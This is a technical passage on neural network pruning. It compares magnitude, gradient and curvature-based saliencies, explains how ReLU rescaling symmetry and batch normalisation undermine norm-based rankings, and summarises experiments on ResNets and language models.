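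Their larger tests used the MONK's problems, three benchmark logic puzzles. Optimal Brain Surgeon cut the networks from 58 weights to 14, from 39 to 15, and from 39 to 4, with no loss of test accuracy. The starting networks were trained with weight decay. Hassibi and Stork did not prune them by magnitude, so we cannot tell from these figures how well magnitude pruning would have done.

In the follow-up paper *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, Hassibi, Stork and colleagues compared the method with Optimal Brain Damage on a noisy classification task, using a 64-weight network. They retrained the network after every Optimal Brain Damage deletion but never after an Optimal Brain Surgeon deletion. Test error fell steadily under Optimal Brain Surgeon until 22 weights had been removed, while under Optimal Brain Damage it moved erratically and rose on average. The researchers suspect that retraining made the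 network fit the noise in its training data again.

Optimal Brain Surgeon needs the whole inverse Hessian, whose size grows with the square of the number of weights. Hassibi and colleagues kept only five dimensions of it to reduce computation, and the MONK's networks then ended with 28, 27 and 11 weights, roughly two or more times as many as with the full matrix. Large models have required other shortcuts. SparseGPT applies the formula to language models one layer at a time, and *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) starts from the same expansion to compress language models through the singular values of their weight matrices.

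### Weight times gradient

Both methods drop the term −gᵢwᵢ because they assume that training has reached a minimum. Engineers often stop training early, when the error on held-out examples stops improving. Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* that the gradient term should be kept in that case.

For example, suppose a weight of 2 has a gradient of 1.5 and a curvature of 1. The gradient term is −3 and the curvature term is 2, so deleting the weight should lower the loss by 1. Optimal Brain Damage would predict a rise of 2. Further training would have shrunk the weight to 0.5. Deletion takes it past that value to 0, where the loss is still lower than it was at 2.

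Weight decay keeps the gradient of the loss from reaching zero even when training converges. If training minimises the loss plus (λ/2)Σwᵢ², it settles where gᵢ = −λwᵢ, and the gradient term in the estimated increase in loss from deleting a weight becomes λwᵢ². This term alone would rank weights exactly by magnitude, but it exceeds the curvature term only for weights whose curvature is below 2λ, and λ is usually small (Laurent and colleagues used 0.0005).

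A simpler score drops the curvature and keeps only the weight times its gradient, which training already computes. In a fully trained network the average gradient is zero, so this score also averages zero, even if its values on individual examples are large. Averaging the absolute value keeps these values from canceling. If a weight of 0.5 has a gradient of 3 on one example and −3 on another, weight times gradient averages 0, while its absolute value averages 1.5. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) used the absolute value for this reason in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, with a channel's output in place of the weight.

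Molchanov and colleagues' 2019 version squares the product gᵢwᵢ. For a network that outputs probabilities and fits its data well, the average squared per-example gradient approximates the curvature hᵢᵢ. The average of (gᵢwᵢ)² over individual examples is then close to hᵢᵢwᵢ², which is twice the Optimal Brain Damage saliency. This helps explain why a score made only from gradients can work after training has converged.

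To test the score, they removed filters one at a time from ResNet-101, an image network, and measured the change in loss. They then compared the ranking of filters by measured change with the ranking by score, using Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Across all the layers they studied, the best version of the score reached 0.965 and the l2 norm of the weights reached 0.587. Within single layers the averages were 0.870 and 0.651, so part of the norm's weakness came from comparing filters across layers. On the smaller ResNet-18, the score's coefficient fell from 0.924 to 0.295 when they computed it before a normalisation layer instead of after it.

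In the 2016 experiments, the norm did about as well as the other measures within the layers of AlexNet, an older image network trained on the large ImageNet collection. The coefficient was 0.57 for the norm and 0.58 for both the gradient score and Optimal Brain Damage. After the same network was trained on a small set of bird photographs, however, the coefficient was 0.36 for the norm and 0.81 for the gradient score.

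Laurent and colleagues compared four scores for individual weights. They pruned three networks very heavily in 140 rounds, recalculating the scores before each round and not retraining between rounds. The table gives the change in loss after the last round.

| Network and share of weights removed | Magnitude | Curvature only | Gradient only | Gradient and curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, 98.85% | 2.02 | 1.83 | 1.17 | 1.05 |
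| VGG11, 95.6% | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| ResNet18, 95.6% | 2.23 | 1.95 | 1.36 | 1.22 |

Magnitude did worst on every network. Adding curvature to the gradient helped only slightly, so the gradient alone, which takes less computation, is usually the better choice. The comparison somewhat favours the calculated scores, because Laurent and colleagues report the best result over several settings of a tuning constant that has no effect on magnitude. On the two larger networks, retraining for one pass through the data erased the calculated scores' advantage in training loss.

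### Masking 1,500 weights in a language model

The same product can also identify the weights a model depends on most. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, score each weight by −gᵢwᵢ, the gradient term in the change in loss from deleting it. A high positive score means deleting the weight should raise the loss.

Researchers scored the weights of the attention and feed-forward layers in three language models, LLaMA3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B, and ranked them across each whole model. They set the weights with extreme scores to zero and tested the models on writing code, solving arithmetic word problems and completing everyday descriptions. Zeroing about 1,500 weights, or 0.5 per million, reduced LLaMA3.2-3B's scores to nearly zero on most of these tasks. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by gradient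 alone or by weight alone did far less damage.

Datta and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a word problem in which Greg and his three younger siblings share $20 equally. After they masked 8,000 weights with the largest absolute scores, the model kept repeating "Greg". When they instead chose the 8,000 weights by value or gradient, using any of six methods, it still correctly answered $5.

The "lowest" weights, one of the six selections, are most likely the most negative weights rather than those closest to zero, because Datta and colleagues list the lowest, the highest and the largest in absolute value separately. If so, the "lowest" weights have large magnitudes, the study never masked the smallest weights, and its results do not show whether small weights are safe to remove. Anyone who wants to cite the study against pruning by magnitude should check the selection code first. The study does establish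 that removing the largest weights is not what harms these models most.

Masking the weights with the most negative scores also made the models collapse. This result is harder to reconcile with the theory, because deleting those weights should lower the loss according to the gradient term alone.

### Where local estimates break down

Datta and colleagues prove that their score gives the change in loss when weights change by a small percentage. Deletion changes a weight by 100%, and the terms the score omits can then be larger than the one it keeps. In the earlier example, a weight of 2 with a gradient of 1.5 had a gradient term of −3. If its curvature were 4 instead of 1, the curvature term would be 8, and deletion would raise the loss by 5, although the gradient term alone predicts a fall of 3. Missing curvature may therefore explain part of the collapse, although Datta and colleagues did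 not measure it.

Adding the curvature term keeps the estimate accurate for larger removals, but only up to a point. Le Cun and colleagues' predictions failed after about 800 deletions, which they blamed partly on higher-order terms, since later deletions involve larger weights. In the 64-weight network, Optimal Brain Surgeon began to do badly after 24 deletions, and Hassibi and colleagues suggest that the quadratic approximation had broken down by then. *Selection Plateau and a Sparsity-Dependent Hierarchy of Pruning Features* (2026) argues informally that the gradient term dominates when little is removed, the curvature terms catch up as more is removed, and third-order terms matter at extreme sparsity. This argument does not apply to a fully trained network, whose gradient term is close to zero before anything is removed.

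An engineer can keep each step small by pruning in many rounds and recalculating the scores each time. When Laurent and colleagues used Optimal Brain Damage and did all the pruning in a single round, the loss diverged in all five of their runs. Using more rounds greatly reduced the damage for every score based on derivatives. They also tried adding a penalty of (λ/2)wᵢ² to each score to discourage deleting large weights, for which the estimate is least reliable. As λ grows, the ranking approaches a ranking by magnitude. Pruning by magnitude therefore amounts to ignoring the derivatives and changing the weights as little as possible.

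ReLU neurons cause a different kind of error, because a deletion can carry a neuron across the bend at zero, and the derivatives at the starting point contain no information about what lies on the other side. Away from the bend, a ReLU is a straight line and adds no curvature of its own. Molchanov and colleagues gave this in 2016 as one reason for leaving out the second-order term.

The expansion can err in both directions in the small network with neurons A and B. For inputs u = 1 and v = 4, both neurons receive a sum of −3 and output 0. Suppose 0 is the correct answer. Small changes to A's weights then have no effect, so every derivative is zero and the expansion predicts that deleting A's weight of −1 won't change the error. But deleting it changes A's sum to 1, so the network outputs 1 and the squared error rises from 0 to 1.

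For u = 4 and v = 1, the network correctly outputs 6. Deleting A's weight of 1 on u changes its sum from 3 to −1. The ReLU then outputs 0, so the network outputs 3 and the squared error is 9. The expansion instead treats A's output as −1, which would make the network's output 2 and the squared error 16. Averaging over many examples reduces such estimation errors, because a single deletion turns the neuron on or off in only some of them.

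Even if each separate estimate is exact, their sum may not equal the increase in loss from removing everything together. In the example with weights 2 and 0.5, deleting each weight while keeping the other fixed raises the loss by 2 and 5 respectively, for a total of 7. Deleting both raises it by 13, because the interaction between them adds 6. The Optimal Brain Surgeon estimates add up to only 0.7, because each is calculated with the other weight adjusted to compensate.

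Interactions among weights matter more as fewer remain. Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, tested two pruning scores built from weights and derivatives on VGG-16 before any training. One of them, the absolute value of weight times gradient, is meant to keep the change in loss small. At high sparsity, plain magnitude could do better than these scores even on the quantities they were designed to optimise. An untrained network is a harder setting than a trained one, but later training cannot explain poor results on those quantities.

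Interactions can also make it unwise to remove parts just because their removal seems to lower the loss. Molchanov and colleagues measured the true change in loss from removing each of the 4,224 channels in a VGG-16 trained to recognise birds. They then removed channels in a fixed order, without retraining. Accuracy was worse when they started with the channels whose removal lowered the loss most than when they started with those whose removal changed it least in either direction. They attribute this to instability from the accumulation of large changes. A better Taylor expansion would not have helped, because the single-channel measurements contained no approximation error.

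## Checking whether weights can be rescaled without changing the network

Rescaling the weights can reverse a ranking by norm without changing the output, as in the two-neuron network. This weakness is more basic than that of a saliency, which can be wrong because it only approximates the loss.

### A penalty that vanishes without pruning anything

Ye and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a deep linear network, which has an even number of layers and no ReLU between them. Training minimises the squared error plus a lasso penalty on every second layer:

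squared error + λ × (|W₂| + |W₄| + … + |W₂ₙ|)

Here |W| is the sum of the absolute weights in a layer. Multiplying every unpenalised layer by a number α above 1 and dividing every penalised layer by α leaves the output unchanged, because there are equally many layers of each kind and the factors cancel. This divides the penalty by α, so increasing α brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero. The total objective therefore has no minimum, unless a network that always outputs zero already fits the data best.

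Rescaling sets no weight to zero, because dividing a nonzero number by α leaves it nonzero. In linear regression, the lasso prunes because lowering the penalty always reduces accuracy. Here, rescaling lowers the penalty without changing the output, so the penalised layers end up with tiny norms but contribute as much as before.

Penalising every layer prevents rescaling from reducing the penalty indefinitely. Suppose a network has two layers with one weight each, and the data require a product of 6. If only the second weight is penalised, the penalty keeps falling as the weights change from 6 and 1 to 60 and 0.1 to 600 and 0.01. If both carry the same lasso penalty, the total penalty is lowest when each weight is about 2.45. Ye and colleagues accept this solution, but the norms now depend on the penalty coefficients. If the first weight's coefficient is four times the second's, the total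 penalty is lowest when the weights are about 1.22 and 4.90. The product is still 6, so the difference between the two norms reflects only the engineer's settings.

Training may also fail to reach the rescaling with the lowest norm penalty. Ye and colleagues note that gradient-based training moves weights along such rescalings very inefficiently. If an engineer adds a norm penalty to an already trained network, the weights may drift along these rescalings for a very long time, and their norms then depend on when training stops.

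Multiplying a whole layer by one number doesn't change how its filters rank by norm, so it makes norm comparisons unreliable only between layers. With ReLU neurons, each neuron can have its own factor, which can also change the ranking within a layer.

### The symmetry of a single ReLU neuron

A ReLU neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights v sends v · ReLU(w·x + b) to the next layer. Multiply w and b by a positive number α. ReLU either keeps its input or replaces it with zero, so ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) for every z. Dividing v by α then gives

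(v/α) · ReLU(αw·x + αb) = (v/α) · α · ReLU(w·x + b) = v · ReLU(w·x + b)

This is the rescaling symmetry. The factor must be positive, because a negative one would turn the neuron off for inputs that used to turn it on. Each hidden neuron and each channel of a convolution layer can have its own factor.

The next layer takes a neuron's output as a predictor, so rescaling the neuron changes that predictor's unit, like the switch from metres to kilometres in the regression example. But a hidden neuron's output has no natural unit, so an analyst can't identify its unit as they could with a distance in kilometres.

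Take two new neurons, A and B, which share one positive input x and have no bias.

| Neuron | Weight in | Weight out | Product | Each weight after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 1.41 |
| B | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.55 |

A adds 2x to the output and B adds 0.3x, so removing A changes the output almost seven times as much. But B's incoming norm is thirty times A's, so pruning by incoming norm would remove A first. Ranking by outgoing norm gives the right order here only by luck. If A had an incoming weight of 20 and an outgoing weight of 0.1, and B had an incoming weight of 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 3, the network would compute the same function, but ranking by outgoing norm would give the wrong order.

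Balancing a neuron means rescaling it so that its incoming and outgoing norms are equal. According to *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023), the factor that does this is the square root of the ratio of the outgoing norm to the incoming norm, which is 14.1 for A and 0.18 for B. After balancing, both norms equal the square root of their product, which rescaling does not change. Ranking balanced neurons by norm therefore gives the same order as ranking the original neurons by the product of their two norms.

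The product also limits how much a neuron without a bias can contribute to the next layer. The size of the contribution is at most the product times the size of the input (all in l2 norms). A neuron with a large product can still contribute little on average, for example if it rarely fires.

The symmetry is exact for ReLU, for leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative inputs instead of zeroing them) and for linear neurons. It is only approximate for smooth functions such as GELU, which many language models use. With an input of 1 and both weights equal to 1, a GELU neuron contributes 0.84 to the next layer. Doubling the incoming weight and halving the outgoing one changes that contribution to 0.98. Other language models use gated neurons, which multiply a smooth function of one weighted sum by a second weighted sum. The second sum is linear, so scaling its weights up and the outgoing weights down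 by the same factor leaves the output unchanged.

### Why training often balances neurons

Ranking by incoming norm often works in practice, so trained networks can't usually be as lopsided as A and B. Part of the reason is a conservation law. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They proved that it never changes the difference

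(incoming norm)² − (outgoing norm)²

of any neuron, where both norms are l2 norms.

Rescaling a neuron leaves the loss unchanged, so the slope of the loss along the rescaling must be zero. The sum of the incoming weights times their gradients therefore equals the same sum for the outgoing weights. Under gradient flow, each squared norm changes at a rate of −2 times its own sum, so the two squared norms change by the same amount and their difference stays constant.

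*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives this law from a general theorem that links symmetries of the loss to conserved quantities. A neuron's bias counts as one of its incoming weights. Du and colleagues proved the law for whole convolution layers, but Kunin and colleagues' version covers any two groups of weights with the symmetry, so it also applies to a single channel.

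A neuron's weights can be unbalanced even if this difference stays constant. If neuron A started training with weights of 0.1 and 20, gradient flow would keep its difference at about −400. But networks usually start with small weights, so the difference is small and matters less as the weights grow. Du and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network whose layers began with squared norms of about 10, 1 and 0.1. After 10,000 steps these were 55.50, 45.65 and 45.46. The gap between the first two layers had barely changed, from about 9 to about 10, but their ratio had fallen from about 10 to 1.2.

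Within one layer, ranking neurons by incoming norm gives the same order as ranking them by the product of incoming and outgoing norms if the difference between the two squared norms is the same for every neuron, even if it isn't zero. The neuron with the larger incoming norm then also has the larger outgoing norm. Standard starting weights roughly meet this condition. Kaiming initialisation, for example, gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron. In a layer of 500 neurons that feeds 10 outputs, every neuron then starts with a squared incoming norm of about 2 and a squared outgoing norm of about 0.04, so the layer is far from balanced, but the difference is about 1.96 for every neuron.

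Random variation in the starting weights can still cause errors if training changes the norms only a little. Suppose the squared incoming norm minus the squared outgoing norm is 1.9 for one neuron and 2.1 for another, and their squared outgoing norms after training are 0.3 and 0.2. The second neuron then has the larger incoming norm (1.52 against 1.48), but the first has the larger product of incoming and outgoing norms (0.81 against 0.68).

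### Weight decay

Weight decay removes the remaining difference. It multiplies all weights by a number slightly below 1 at every step, which shrinks both squared norms and the difference between them by the same percentage. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0001, plain gradient descent needs about 35,000 steps to halve the difference.

If training reaches a minimum of the loss plus the weight-decay penalty, every neuron that has the rescaling symmetry is exactly balanced. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) calls this the neural balance theorem and states it for networks of any architecture. Balancing an unbalanced neuron would lower the penalty without changing the output, so a network with an unbalanced neuron cannot be at a minimum. For example, balancing neuron A reduces the sum of its squared weights from 400 to 4.

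Balance also changes the effect of weight decay. For a balanced neuron, half the sum of the squared norms of its incoming and outgoing weights equals the product of the two norms. *PathProx* (2022) uses this to show that weight decay effectively penalises that product. In a network with one hidden layer, the total penalty is then proportional to the sum of these products over all neurons, which works like a lasso on whole neurons. Unlike ridge regression, weight decay in a ReLU network can set all of a neuron's weights to zero, because it acts on incoming and outgoing weights together.

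*On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) proves that as the weight-decay penalty goes to zero, the minimisers approach only the smallest-norm weights among those with the best fit. In theory, even very weak weight decay therefore selects a balanced version, provided that training finds the minimum.

Practical training often does not meet that condition. Engineers stop training early, and they use finite steps, which Kunin and colleagues show break the conservation law. Du and colleagues left momentum and adaptive methods to future work, although engineers train most language models with adaptive methods. Normalisation layers also change the symmetry, because they cancel the scale of the weights before them. Even perfect balance only makes each neuron's incoming and outgoing weight norms equal, which does not guarantee that a neuron with small weights is unimportant.

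Some researchers also rescale networks on purpose. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by α divides their gradients by α, so each training step changes them by a percentage that is α² times smaller. Two copies that start with the same function therefore train differently. In *Path-conditioned training*, Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) choose the scaling factors before training to speed it up. On a ten-class image task, the rescaled networks reached the same training accuracy in up to 1.5 times fewer epochs (passes through the data). A convolutional network also reached 80% test accuracy, compared with 77% without rescaling. Calculating the factors took at most about as long as one epoch.

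Their method is not designed to equalize norms. Where the conservation law holds, any imbalance it introduces at the start of training persists unless weight decay removes it. An engineer who receives a trained network should therefore ask whether anyone rescaled it before, during or after training.

### Path-magnitude

An engineer can also avoid the problem by using a score that rescaling cannot change, such as path-magnitude. A path runs from an input, or from a neuron's bias, through the network to an output. Its value is the absolute value of the product of the weights along it. The path-magnitude of a weight is the sum of these values over all the paths that pass through it.

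Rescaling a neuron does not change this sum. Each path through the neuron uses one of its incoming weights (or its bias) and one outgoing weight, so the factors α and 1/α cancel. Both of neuron A's weights have a path-magnitude of 2, and both of neuron B's have 0.3.

Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, proved that path-magnitude limits the damage from pruning. When an engineer sets a group of weights to zero, then for every input

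change in output ≤ (sum of the removed weights' path-magnitudes) × max(1, largest absolute input value)

If the network has several outputs, the left side is the sum of their absolute changes. The result is the kind of guarantee Ye and colleagues asked for when they questioned thresholding. It covers networks with convolutions, pooling, skip connections and batch normalisation, but not those with attention, so it does not apply to most language models.

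If neuron B's input never exceeds 4, removing its incoming weight changes the output by at most 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, which happens at x = 4. Adding the limits for its two weights gives 2.4, but removing both still changes the output by at most 1.2, because the sum counts the same path twice.

In large networks the limit can be much looser. It ignores the signs of the paths, so it adds up contributions that cancel. Suppose two neurons each compute ReLU(x), and their outgoing weights are 1 and −1. Removing both weights has no effect, but the limit allows a change of 2x for x above 1. The limit also treats every path as active, and Lebeurrier and colleagues put the number of paths in ResNet-18 at around 10⁵³. If the total is small, pruning is safe, but it may also be safe when the total is large.

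A program can compute the score without listing the paths. It replaces every weight by its absolute value, runs the network once to get the sum over all paths, and computes the gradient of this sum. Each weight's path-magnitude is its absolute value times its gradient, which has the same form as the weight-times-gradient saliency but needs no data. SynFlow, a method for pruning networks before training, uses almost the same product. Gonon and colleagues computed the score for all the weights of ResNet-18 in 32 milliseconds, compared with 3.2 for magnitude and between 51 and 155 for an estimate of the Optimal Brain Damage saliency.

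Path-magnitude still depends on the units of the inputs, which therefore need a common scale, as they do in regression.

### What rescaling did to ResNet-18

Gonon and colleagues tested both scores on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs with weight decay. They ranked all the weights of the convolution layers and the final layer together and set the lowest-ranked share to zero. They then reset the remaining weights to the values they had after epoch 5 and trained for another 85 epochs.

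In a second version, they rescaled the trained network before pruning it. ResNet-18 consists of blocks with two convolution layers each. For every channel between the two layers of a block, they randomly chose a factor of 1, 128 or 4096. They multiplied the channel's filter in the first layer by this factor and divided the second layer's weights for that channel by it. They also adjusted the normalisation layer in between so that the network's output stayed the same.

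The table shows the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly after retraining. The unpruned network scored 67.7%.

| Share of weights removed | Magnitude, not rescaled | Magnitude, rescaled | Path-magnitude, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.0 | 68.8 | 68.6 |
| 20% | 69.0 | 68.7 | 68.8 |
| 40% | 68.8 | 63.1 | 68.6 |
| 60% | 68.2 | 57.5 | 67.9 |
| 80% | 66.5 | 15.8 | 66.0 |

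At 80% sparsity, rescaling the weights before magnitude pruning cut accuracy from 66.5% to 15.8%. Retraining always began from the original epoch 5 weights, not the rescaled ones, so the whole loss came from the choice of which weights to delete.

The number of weights that rescaling shrinks may explain why the damage begins between 20% and 40%. The second layers of the blocks hold about 54% of the weights that Gonon and colleagues could prune. On average, the rescaling draws a factor of 128 or 4096 for two thirds of the channels, so it shrinks about 36% of all prunable weights at least 128-fold. A single threshold that removes 40% of the network deletes nearly all of these first, which disconnects about two thirds of the channels inside the blocks from the layers that follow. The filters that compute those channels remain, with huge weights, but no longer affect the network's output.

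Without rescaling, magnitude did slightly better than path-magnitude at every level, by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. Ordinary training had not produced the kind of imbalance that ruins a ranking by magnitude. With such an imbalance, relying on the ranking can destroy a network, but here that happened only after deliberate rescaling by factors of up to 4096. The experiment does not show how often networks in use are unbalanced enough to matter.

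The test also does not show that the two scores pick weights that are equally harmless to remove, because 85 epochs of retraining can hide large differences in the immediate damage from pruning. Gonon and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept and used training settings that were standard for magnitude pruning.

### Scores that use both sides of a neuron

Yan, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Channel Pruning via Multi-Criteria based on Weight Dependency*, argue that a channel's score should include the next-layer weights that take the channel as input, because pruning the channel removes them too. They add the l1 norm of these weights to the l1 norm of the channel's filter.

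For neurons A and B, the sums are 20.1 and 3.1, which is the right order. But rescaling changes the sum. If we multiply B's incoming weight by 100 and divide its outgoing weight by 100, B's sum becomes about 300 and exceeds A's. The product of two positive numbers is never more than the square of half their sum, so a channel with a small sum must also have a small product, but a channel with a large sum may have a large or small product. A small incoming norm doesn't guarantee a small product, because the outgoing weight may be large, as it is for A.

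Yan and colleagues removed 92.9% of the parameters of a VGG-16 and, after retraining, lost only 0.28 percentage points of accuracy on a ten-class image test. Their full score also includes how many parameters and how much computation each channel uses, so this result doesn't show how much the outgoing weights helped.

Saliencies based on derivatives account for both sides of the rescaling automatically. When a weight is multiplied by α, its gradient is divided by α and its curvature by α², so weight times gradient and curvature times squared weight both stay the same. Gonon and colleagues prove this for the Optimal Brain Damage saliency. In practice, programs estimate the curvature from random vectors because calculating it exactly takes too long for large networks. Gonon and colleagues used a single random vector, and the resulting saliency estimate changed under rescaling in every experiment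 they ran.

Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, proposes a score for whole neurons:

(variance of the neuron's output) × (outgoing norm)²

The score applies when the engineer replaces the neuron's output with its mean and adds that constant's effect to the next layer's biases. If the next layer is the final one and no activation function follows it, the score is exactly the average squared change in the network's outputs, summed over the outputs. Rescaling by α multiplies the variance by α² and divides the squared outgoing norm by α², so the score stays the same.

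Asiaee tested how rescaling changes which neurons are selected in the last hidden layer of two image networks. Asiaee rescaled each neuron by a random factor between 0.01 and 100, and used each score to select the better half of the neurons before and after rescaling. Asiaee then measured agreement as the number of neurons in both selections divided by the number in at least one, which is 1 for identical selections and about 0.33 for random ones.

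| Network and range of factors | Asiaee's score | Variance alone | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, 0.01 to 100 | 1.000 | 0.346 | 0.359 |
| Small convolutional network, 0.1 to 10 | 1.000 | 0.371 | 0.378 |
| ResNet-56, 0.01 to 100 | 1.000 | 0.374 | 0.352 |
| ResNet-56, 0.1 to 10 | 1.000 | 0.389 | 0.361 |

Even rescaling by factors between 0.1 and 10 made the selections by variance and magnitude almost random. Measuring a neuron's output on real data therefore does not solve the problem unless the score also includes the outgoing weights.

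Asiaee's score is defined so that rescaling the weights doesn't change its result, but this alone doesn't make it better at pruning an ordinary network. On ResNet-56 without rescaling or retraining, keeping half of the neurons gave an accuracy of 53.4% with Asiaee's score and 52.6% with variance alone. Keeping a quarter gave 28.4% and 28.6%. In a test on a small vision transformer, all the methods came within 0.7 percentage points of the unpruned network after retraining, and removing neurons at random gave the best result. In these tests, as in the ResNet-18 experiment, using a scale-dependent score on a network that nobody had rescaled did almost no harm.

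### Dividing by an uncertainty

Ko and colleagues' criterion divides each weight by its uncertainty, much as a t ratio does. This removes the effect of rescaling only if the uncertainty changes by the same factor as the weight. Pal and Rai (2026) show in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* that a standard estimate of the uncertainty does not.

The Laplace approximation treats each trained weight as the centre of a bell curve. If we ignore interactions between weights, the variance of the curve is 1 ÷ (curvature + λ), where λ is the prior precision, which is larger when the analyst expects weights more strongly to be near zero. Multiplying a weight by α divides its curvature by α² but leaves λ unchanged, so the ratio of the weight to its standard deviation depends on the scaling.

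The usual way of choosing λ from the training data makes this worse, because it gives different values for networks that compute the same function. Pal and Rai derive a formula for a single neuron with one weight in and one out. For 100 observations with an input of 1 and a noise variance of 1, it gives a λ of 0.0025 for neuron A with weights 0.1 and 20, and 0.25 after balancing, when both weights are 1.41. Pal and Rai fix this by rescaling the network to a fixed ratio of incoming to outgoing norms before estimating anything. All rescaled copies then give the same uncertainty about the network's predictions. If we convert the weights' uncertainties back to the original scale, each uncertainty changes in proportion to its weight, so the ratio between each weight and its uncertainty can serve as a score that doesn't change with rescaling.

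### Inspecting a trained network

An engineer can check for imbalance without data by dividing each neuron's outgoing norm by its incoming norm. This ratio is 200 for A and 0.033 for B. If the ratios within a layer are similar, ranking its neurons by incoming norm gives almost the same order as ranking them by the product of the two norms. If the ratios differ by large factors, the engineer can rank by the product or balance the network before ranking by incoming norm.

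Balancing a deep network takes several rounds. The outgoing weights of one layer are the incoming weights of the next, so balancing one neuron slightly unbalances the neurons it connects to. Each adjustment lowers the sum of all squared weights, and the engineer repeats the adjustments until the norms stop changing.

A ranking from someone else's code needs a different check, modelled on Asiaee's experiment. The engineer rescales each neuron by a random factor, runs the code on the original and rescaled networks, and compares the rankings. Any difference beyond rounding error comes from the scaling, because the two networks compute the same function. It helps to confirm this by comparing their outputs, which never differed by more than 0.00001 in Asiaee's tests. A larger difference usually means the rescaling missed something, such as a bias or a second layer that receives the same channel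 through a skip connection.

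## Reading norms in networks with normalisation layers

Most modern image networks place a batch normalisation layer after each convolution. This layer cancels the scale of a filter's weights, so the filter's norm can change by almost any factor without affecting the layer's output, even if no other weights change to compensate. The product of a neuron's incoming and outgoing norms, which gives a stable ranking for plain ReLU neurons, is therefore no longer reliable here.

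### What batch normalisation cancels

Let z be the output of a filter at one position in one image. During training, batch normalisation computes the mean and variance of z over all positions and images in a batch, and then returns

gamma × (z − mean) ÷ √(variance + ε) + beta

Gamma and beta are learned numbers, one of each per channel, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Now multiply every weight in the filter by a positive number r. Each z becomes rz, the mean becomes r times as large and the variance r² times as large. The layer returns

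gamma × (rz − r × mean) ÷ √(r² × variance + ε) + beta

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by r gives

gamma × (z − mean) ÷ √(variance + ε/r²) + beta

Only the term ε/r² depends on r. Suppose the variance is 1 and ε is 0.00001, a common value. Dividing the filter by 10 changes the standardised value by 0.05%. Dividing it by 1,000 raises ε/r² to 10, which shrinks the channel's variation to about 30% of its original size. The norm therefore matters only when it is so small that ε/r² is no longer negligible compared with the variance.

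Once training ends, a batch normalisation layer uses a stored mean and variance instead of those of the current batch. An engineer who multiplies a filter in a finished network by r also has to multiply the stored mean by r and the stored variance by r², or the output will change.

*Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) compares several types of normalisation. Batch normalisation cancels the scale of each filter separately. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) and RMSNorm compute their statistics across all the neurons in a layer, so they cancel only a scale factor shared by the whole layer. If two neurons output 3 and 4, RMSNorm turns these into 0.85 and 1.13. Doubling the first neuron's weights changes the results to 1.18 and 0.78. The size of a neuron's weight norm relative to others in the same layer therefore still affects the output.

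Ye and colleagues' second objection to norm penalties is that when batch normalisation follows a convolution, an optimiser can shrink the filters almost to nothing, and the penalty with them, without hurting the network's predictions.

### What sets a filter's norm

In practice, weight decay doesn't shrink these filters to zero, because the gradient steps lengthen them. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, work out where the two effects balance. The argument uses two consequences of the cancellation, with ε ignored and norms measured in l2.

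Scaling a filter doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to the filter's weights. The gradient also shrinks as the filter grows, because a step of fixed length turns a long filter through a smaller angle than a short one. If the gradient has length G when the filter's norm is 1, it has length G ÷ |w| when the norm is |w|.

One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η (the step size) and weight decay λ gives

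new w = (1 − ηλ)w − η × gradient

The two parts are perpendicular, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the new squared norm:

(1 − ηλ)²|w|² + η²G² ÷ |w|²

The norm stays constant when the decay removes as much as the gradient adds. Ignoring the tiny term (ηλ)², this happens when 2ηλ|w|² = η²G² ÷ |w|², or

|w|⁴ = ηG² ÷ 2λ

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0001, a filter with G = 0.1 settles at a norm of about 1.5, and one with G = 1 at about 4.7. Reducing the decay tenfold raises both norms by a factor of 1.78, although neither filter has become more important. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, multiplies the right-hand side by 1 ÷ (1 − momentum), so the usual momentum of 0.9 also raises every norm by a factor of 1.78.

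G carries some information about the filter. The gradient reaching a filter has both gamma and the sensitivity of the loss to the channel as factors. All else being equal, a filter whose gamma is a hundred times smaller has a norm ten times smaller. This gives norm rankings some basis in networks trained by gradient descent. But G comes from individual batches, and Kosson and colleagues assume that most of it is noise, with different batches turning the filter in different directions. A filter whose gradients differ little between batches can have a small G and still be essential.

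Kosson and colleagues stress that the derivation describes a random walk rather than real training. They tested it on ResNet-50, an image network, and on a small language model with standardised weights. In every layer whose scale cancels, the angle through which the weights turned per step settled close to the predicted value, even where the norms differed. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) derives a related result, that the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm converges to the same value in all normalised layers. In the balance above, this ratio equals √(2λ/η), so it depends only on the training settings.

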